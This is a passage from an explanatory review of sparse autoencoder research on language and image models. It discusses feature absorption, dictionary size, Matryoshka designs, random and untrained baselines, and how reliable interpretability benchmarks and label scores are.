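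The best L0 was lower in the earlier study of first letters, where elements in Gemma-2-2B were cleanest at 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The studies used different kinds of SAE, and first letters are a much narrower test than the roughly 100 probing tasks behind the figure of 200. The best L0 may also differ between concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a sign of this at an L0 of 750, where some elements seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

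### Which dictionary size is right

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues asked whether larger SAEs simply add features to those of smaller ones. They sorted the larger SAE's elements into those that represent something new and those that resemble elements of the smaller SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a third of the elements were new when the dictionary doubled in size.

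If a dictionary of 1,000 elements doubled in size by keeping the old elements and adding 1,000 new ones, half of the larger dictionary would be new. The actual share is a third, so about 667 of the 2,000 elements are new and the other 1,333 represent what 1,000 represented before. Part of the growth therefore goes into describing the same things with fewer active elements, as the L1 calculation predicts.

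Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary elements of the first. In an earlier version of this work, an element for Einstein broke down into pieces such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". We would expect the last piece if the Einstein element had absorbed the feature for the letter. But a meta-SAE also has a sparsity constraint, so its pieces aren't necessarily more basic units of the network.

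Leask and colleagues concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommended trying several sizes for each task. They were unsure whether a network has one correct set of units.

*HiPACE* (2026) offers more hope of predicting what an SAE will do. It examines when an SAE will represent a family such as fruit by one shared direction, and when it will keep the differences between apples, bananas and pears. The predicted ordering held for SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, including on held-out word families. Confusingly, the paper uses "absorption" for the case where the shared direction replaces the specific ones.

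### Repairs and their costs

Bussmann and colleagues tried to avoid having to choose a dictionary size by training several nested dictionaries together. In their Matryoshka SAEs, the first 2,048 elements have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors at all five sizes.

This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the dog element but not the labrador element. Its squared error on each labrador is 1 if the dog element fires and 2 if it doesn't, so training favors keeping the dog element active. This only works when the parent and child are in different layers of the nest, because two elements that both belong to the first 2,048 can still merge.

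Bussmann and colleagues compared the design with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Both had 40 active elements per token on average.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Elements needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72 percent | 70 percent |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50 percent longer |

The Matryoshka SAE also did better when researchers tried to remove one concept without affecting others, and its features were about as easy to label. Its slightly lower reconstruction accuracy is a poor reason to reject it, because reconstruction error can be misleading.

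Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but are more prone to hedging, because their inner dictionaries are small. Hedging adds some of the child feature's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. Giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss nearly removed both problems in an artificial example. On Gemma-2-2B, a moderate reduction improved several benchmark scores. But no single set of weights can balance the two effects for every family of features.

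A Matryoshka SAE also builds in the assumption that general features exist. The activations in the labrador example have two equally good descriptions. The network might add a labrador direction to a dog direction, or it might have one direction for labradors and another for all other dogs, 45 degrees apart. Both networks would produce identical activations, so an SAE can't distinguish them. In either case, an ordinary SAE would favor the second description and a Matryoshka SAE would favor the first.

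Choosing between the descriptions requires evidence about what the network does with its activations. That evidence exists for first letters, because removing the S direction from the element for "short" removed the element's effect. The low absorption rate of Matryoshka SAEs on first letters is therefore a real improvement. For most other features, nobody has done the equivalent experiment.

Other researchers have imposed hierarchies more directly. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods identified a parent and child by checking that the child fires only when the parent does. They add a requirement that links the two in the reconstruction, and report that their SAE learns many more such pairs while staying competitive on standard benchmarks. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes that Jenatton and colleagues used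 penalties that arrange dictionary elements in a tree before SAEs became popular. It also describes an encoder that chooses elements one at a time and finds hierarchical structure that ordinary SAEs miss.

Replacing L1 with TopK doesn't solve these problems. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs as well. BatchTopK SAEs also seem to hedge more than L1 SAEs, probably in part because an element that picks up a piece of a correlated feature can fire more often, which L1 discourages. JumpReLU did better than BatchTopK at high L0, perhaps because it can set a separate threshold for each element.

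The choice of encoder also adds assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) shows that ReLU and JumpReLU encoders work best when a flat boundary can separate the inputs that contain a concept from those that don't. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions, because it gives an input no extra active elements when its concepts need more dimensions. An SAE can miss a concept that doesn't fit its encoder's assumptions, even if sparsity itself causes no distortion.

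### Sparse codes for faces and for language models

SAEs make the codes sparse, as Hoyer did when he got whole faces from one data set and oriented edges from another. The merged labrador element is the same kind of result, because it keeps the code sparse by replacing two elements that would otherwise have to be active together.

As with Hoyer's images, we need a standard from outside the factorization to judge whether this is a mistake. For a language model, that standard would be what the model uses in its computation, which the sparsity penalty contains no information about.

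The comparison with Hoyer fails in two ways, the first of which is dictionary size. Hoyer's sparse codes used only two or three of 49 elements per photograph, so each element had to cover much of a face. The SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained had 65,536 elements for 2,304 dimensions, with 40 typically active per token. Forty elements can combine in many ways, so an SAE at this setting is far from giving every activation its own prototype. Its distortions mostly come from having room for narrow elements that cover some of the cases a general element would otherwise represent. Sparse codes therefore tend to make an SAE's elements too specific, rather than too broad as Hoyer's were.

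The other difference is that Hoyer's setting applied to each element across all the photographs, whereas an SAE limits the activity on each input. One SAE element can therefore fire on half of all tokens and another on one in a million, so SAEs avoid the problem Hoyer's method had with bars that appeared with unequal frequency.

Absorption also resembles what happened to the torso in Donoho and Stodden's Swimmer images, though this is an inference from the two sets of results. The dog direction appears with every labrador, as the torso does with every limb, so either can be merged into the elements it accompanies without changing the data.

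Plain NMF can divide the torso among the elements in several ways that fit the figures equally well, but these divisions incur different sparsity penalties. The torso covers 12 pixels and each limb covers 6. With elements of length one, a separate torso element gives each figure an L1 penalty of about 13.3. Attaching the whole torso to the left-arm elements lowers the penalty to 11.6, and spreading it evenly over all four limbs lowers it to 10.4. The penalty would therefore resolve the ambiguity by adding a faint torso to every limb element.

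A real SAE would probably avoid this error, because its offset could represent a torso that appears in every image without adding to the sparsity penalty. The offset can't represent the dog direction this way, because that direction is present in only some inputs.

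## Is a readable feature a real one?

A dog feature that doesn't activate for labradors would still be easy to label, and the dictionary containing it would still reconstruct every dog perfectly. Yet readable labels and good reconstruction have been the main evidence that learned parts are real since 1999, when Lee and Seung published their images of noses and lists of words. This evidence is weaker the more often it also appears when a method has not found real features. Researchers have checked for this with artificial data, partly random sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and untrained networks.

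### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four kinds of SAE, all with the correct dictionary size and average number of active elements.

When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a dictionary element with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it limits the number of active elements on each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

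In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common.

With these frequencies, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 percent account for about 99 percent. An SAE can therefore miss most features and still reconstruct typical activations well. Someone might study ordinary text without ever noticing the gaps in the TopK dictionary, and notice them only when looking for a rare and dangerous feature.

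The features in this test were independent, so Korznikov and colleagues also tried SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features are correlated. With 20 active elements, the average similarity between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same benchmark with its recommended settings, and they scored between 0.56 and 0.79 on a related measure. Those 35 included all three designs that had done badly, so training settings may explain part of the failure. Korznikov and colleagues' results still show that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery.

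### Partly random autoencoders

For real language models, where this check is impossible, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs that could not learn properly would get worse scores on the usual tests. They froze different parts of the SAE at random values:

- With a frozen decoder, every dictionary element keeps its random direction and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the elements can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
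- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's directions stay random, so chance largely decides which inputs activate each element. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the dictionary.

The main tests used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. In the readability test, a language model labeled 200 random features and then used each label to separate 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 that did not. The probing test measured how well the single best element could detect a concept such as a text's language or topic. The editing test, called RAVEL, copied some coefficients from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

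Korznikov and colleagues report in their abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs in readability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all of these scores, however, as the results for BatchTopK show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
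| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs at another layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, training each SAE three times. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. It would be fairer to say that the baselines "nearly match" fully trained SAEs than that they "match" them.

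The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. An element with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any given feature, so training can turn each element to a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature. In the absorption study, a similarity of only 0.12 was enough to affect the model's spelling.

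In a stricter version, Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, so the dictionary elements could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68 and the probing score 0.64. An SAE can therefore do fairly well on these tests even if its dictionary elements point mostly in arbitrary directions.

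### What the tests can detect

The SAE with the frozen decoder scored well on probing because probing uses only the codes, and its encoder was trained. Label scores also depend only on when a feature fires. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the dictionary of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each element received another element's direction. Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights and the same average number of active elements.

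| SAE | Probing with five elements | Label score | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled dictionary | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random weights | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Shuffling made the dictionary useless but did not change the label scores or probing results. A high label score is therefore evidence about a feature's inputs but not about its direction, which researchers use to steer a model.

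The relevant baselines for readability are those with a random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues found that only about 30 percent of the features in their frozen-encoder SAE had label scores above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Training therefore makes features more readable. But 30 percent of 73,728 random directions is still a large number, and a researcher who showed only the best ones could fill a page with convincing examples. One of these features had a label about words expressing kindness and positive traits.

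The random SAE's label score of 0.69 also looks better than it is. The standard test in *SAEBench* uses 14 passages per feature, 10 of them chosen at random. If those 10 don't activate the feature, a judge who always answers that it won't fire scores about 0.71. The random SAE's labels did slightly worse than that, and the original's 0.79 is only modestly better. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so guessing would score 0.5 and their 0.90 is a much stronger result.

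Editing scores need the same care. On Llama-3-8B, one of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing. It still had an editing score of 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE, so we can learn little about either SAE from a near tie on that model. On the middle layer of Gemma, random weights score only 0.29, so a soft-frozen SAE's 0.73 is a real achievement.

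Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each measure separately. This would be a clear improvement, as long as people also report how a completely failed SAE would score.

### Features from untrained networks

A feature can also be readable because of the text, even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some had Pythia's initial weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

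A language model labeled 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether the words marked in a passage fitted the label. For the largest model size, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. For the smallest, the random networks scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores differed between a trained one-layer network and a random one.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so nothing in the input marked two occurrences as the same word. Label scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that the other random networks scored so well because they turn the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can then learn a feature for that word, and a feature that fires only on "trainers" or "papers" is very easy to label.

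A feature that fires on a single word in a random network is real in the sense that the activations contain information about the word, but it reflects the input rather than anything the network learned. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features fired on many different words while still fitting their labels. In random networks, features stayed tied to one or a few words, and those that fired on more words were harder to label.

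Heap and colleagues' result means that an average label score can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Their word-spread measure is a useful addition, but only in combination with a label score, because an incoherent feature can also fire on many words, as in the control.

Tests based on known concepts should be harder for an untrained network to pass. RAVEL is the clearest case, because it involves editing facts about things like Paris, and a random network stores none. *SAEBench* reports that its tests based on known concepts gave quite different patterns for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and attributes this to the smaller model handling things like spelling and professions less well. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from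 trained networks than from random ones.

Some tests of this kind can mislead, though. A probe for French could succeed on a random network by using features for common French words. Known concepts are also a small sample of what a language model represents, so these tests leave out most features in a dictionary.

### Which benchmarks track known features

Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, audited six of its measures. The most direct check used SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 known features. Chanin built artificial versions of three tests and compared the scores of the 35 SAEs with how well each SAE had recovered the true features. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures give the SAEs the same order, −1 if they give opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

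Probing did well for features that the SAEs had room to learn, where its correlation with recovery was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task. But it was not informative among the better SAEs. With 16 elements, nearly all of them detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, even though their dictionaries still differed considerably from the true one.

Two tests of whether an SAE separates concepts did badly. In one, spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier that confuses, say, profession with gender, then delete the SAE elements most associated with gender and check whether the classifier improves. With the usual 10 elements deleted, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin deleted 500 elements, the correlation between an SAE's score and its recovery of the true features was −0.64, so better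 SAEs tended to score worse.

Targeted probe perturbation deletes the elements for one category, such as one profession, and checks that classifiers for the other categories still work. Scores on this test had a correlation of −0.03 with recovery at the usual setting. When Chanin deleted 500 elements from SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, scores on both tests also fell over the course of training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

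This affects earlier conclusions about SAE designs. *SAEBench* had found Matryoshka SAEs best on five measures, including these two. The best evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is their low absorption rate, which doesn't depend on either measure.

Similar SAEs are hard to tell apart, even with the better tests. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and on several measures a different variant scored best in each round. A researcher who trained each variant only once would have seen a clear result that was mostly due to chance.

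The audit couldn't check label scores or RAVEL against known features, because both need real language. It also can't show that language models contain features like those in SynthSAEBench, which builds its activations from sparse sums of fixed directions. But it can help researchers discard tests that fail even when the theory behind SAEs is true.

### Features that match human concepts

With images, people can supply the list of parts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds, annotated for attributes such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes, annotated for objects. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute, they looked for up to three features that together fired on the photographs with that attribute and not on the rest.

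Such a match could be a coincidence. For example, a feature matched to "spotted" might respond to branches if birds with spotted breasts usually sit on them. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as the same bird with a solid breast and a spotted one, and checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. If the matches are right, changing the breast from solid to spotted should turn on the features matched to "spotted" and turn off those matched to "solid".

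Scores on this editing test dropped almost to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, and the matching scores also fell clearly. Three existing measures were less reliable. One barely distinguished trained SAEs from random activations, another could not distinguish them on the birds, and a third rated the untrained SAE above the trained one.

The two new scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. As Klotz and colleagues enlarged a TopK dictionary for the bird photographs from 128 elements to 2,048, its features matched the annotations increasingly well, but their response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more candidate features, so more of them will match the annotations without representing the attribute. Anyone who searches a huge SAE for the feature that best fits a concept runs the same risk.

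This is the closest anyone has come to checking parts like those Lee and Seung found in faces against known correct answers, but it still measures how well features match people's concepts rather than the network's. A feature for something the annotators didn't think of gets no credit, even if the network relies on it. Changing the picture shows what a feature responds to, but not whether the model uses that feature. The largest dictionary had 4,096 elements, far fewer than SAEs for language models usually have.

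### Chance correlations

Searching thousands of features for one that fits a concept can produce false discoveries, a familiar problem in statistics. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs, a method that limits the expected share of false discoveries. The researcher makes a fake copy of every feature. The copies correlate with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but add no information about the label being predicted.

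A classifier then uses the originals and the copies together. Each feature's score W is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. For a feature that has nothing to do with the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep false discoveries to 10 percent, the researcher chooses the lowest threshold t for which

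(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a feature for dates or French words may be real and have nothing to do with whether a reviewer liked a film. The test can also miss a relevant feature if other features carry the same information.

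The guarantee holds only if the copies imitate the features accurately. Enkhbayar made the copies with a bell-curve approximation, which fits SAE coefficients poorly because they are never negative and are usually zero. The experiment also used only one small model and one random seed.

Knockoffs would still be useful for a researcher who has thousands of candidate features and wants to know which are related to a particular label. But knockoffs can't show that the network learned those features. An SAE trained on a random network could have a feature for the word "terrible", and a sound knockoff test would correctly select it.

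### Tests that were possible in 1999

Lee and Seung could have run simple versions of several of these tests. The most revealing would have been to try non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) on a second set of faces, like the one from which Li and colleagues got whole faces rather than parts in 2001. It would also have helped to try images built from known parts, such as the bars and stick figures others used within a few years.

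The face result would probably have passed a comparison with a random baseline. One could shuffle each pixel's values among the photographs, which keeps the pixel's range of brightness but destroys any pattern it shares with its neighbors. If NMF then produced scattered specks instead of noses, the noses must have come from the faces. The text result might have done less well in such a comparison. If Lee and Seung had asked people to name topics made from shuffled articles, they would have learned how easily a reader finds a theme in a list like "person", "example", "time" and "people".

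SAE researchers now routinely do some of this. They try their methods on several models, and *SAEBench* covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They also commonly run tests with known features, although Korznikov and colleagues point out that earlier tests typically used dictionaries only about twice as large as the number of dimensions, which makes recovery easier.

Random baselines are not yet routine. SAEBench compares SAEs with principal component analysis and, for probing, with the model's own activation coordinates. Neither comparison would reveal that a partly random SAE scores almost as well as a fully trained one, or that an untrained network gives equally readable features. Computing time is not much of an obstacle at this scale, since each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor.
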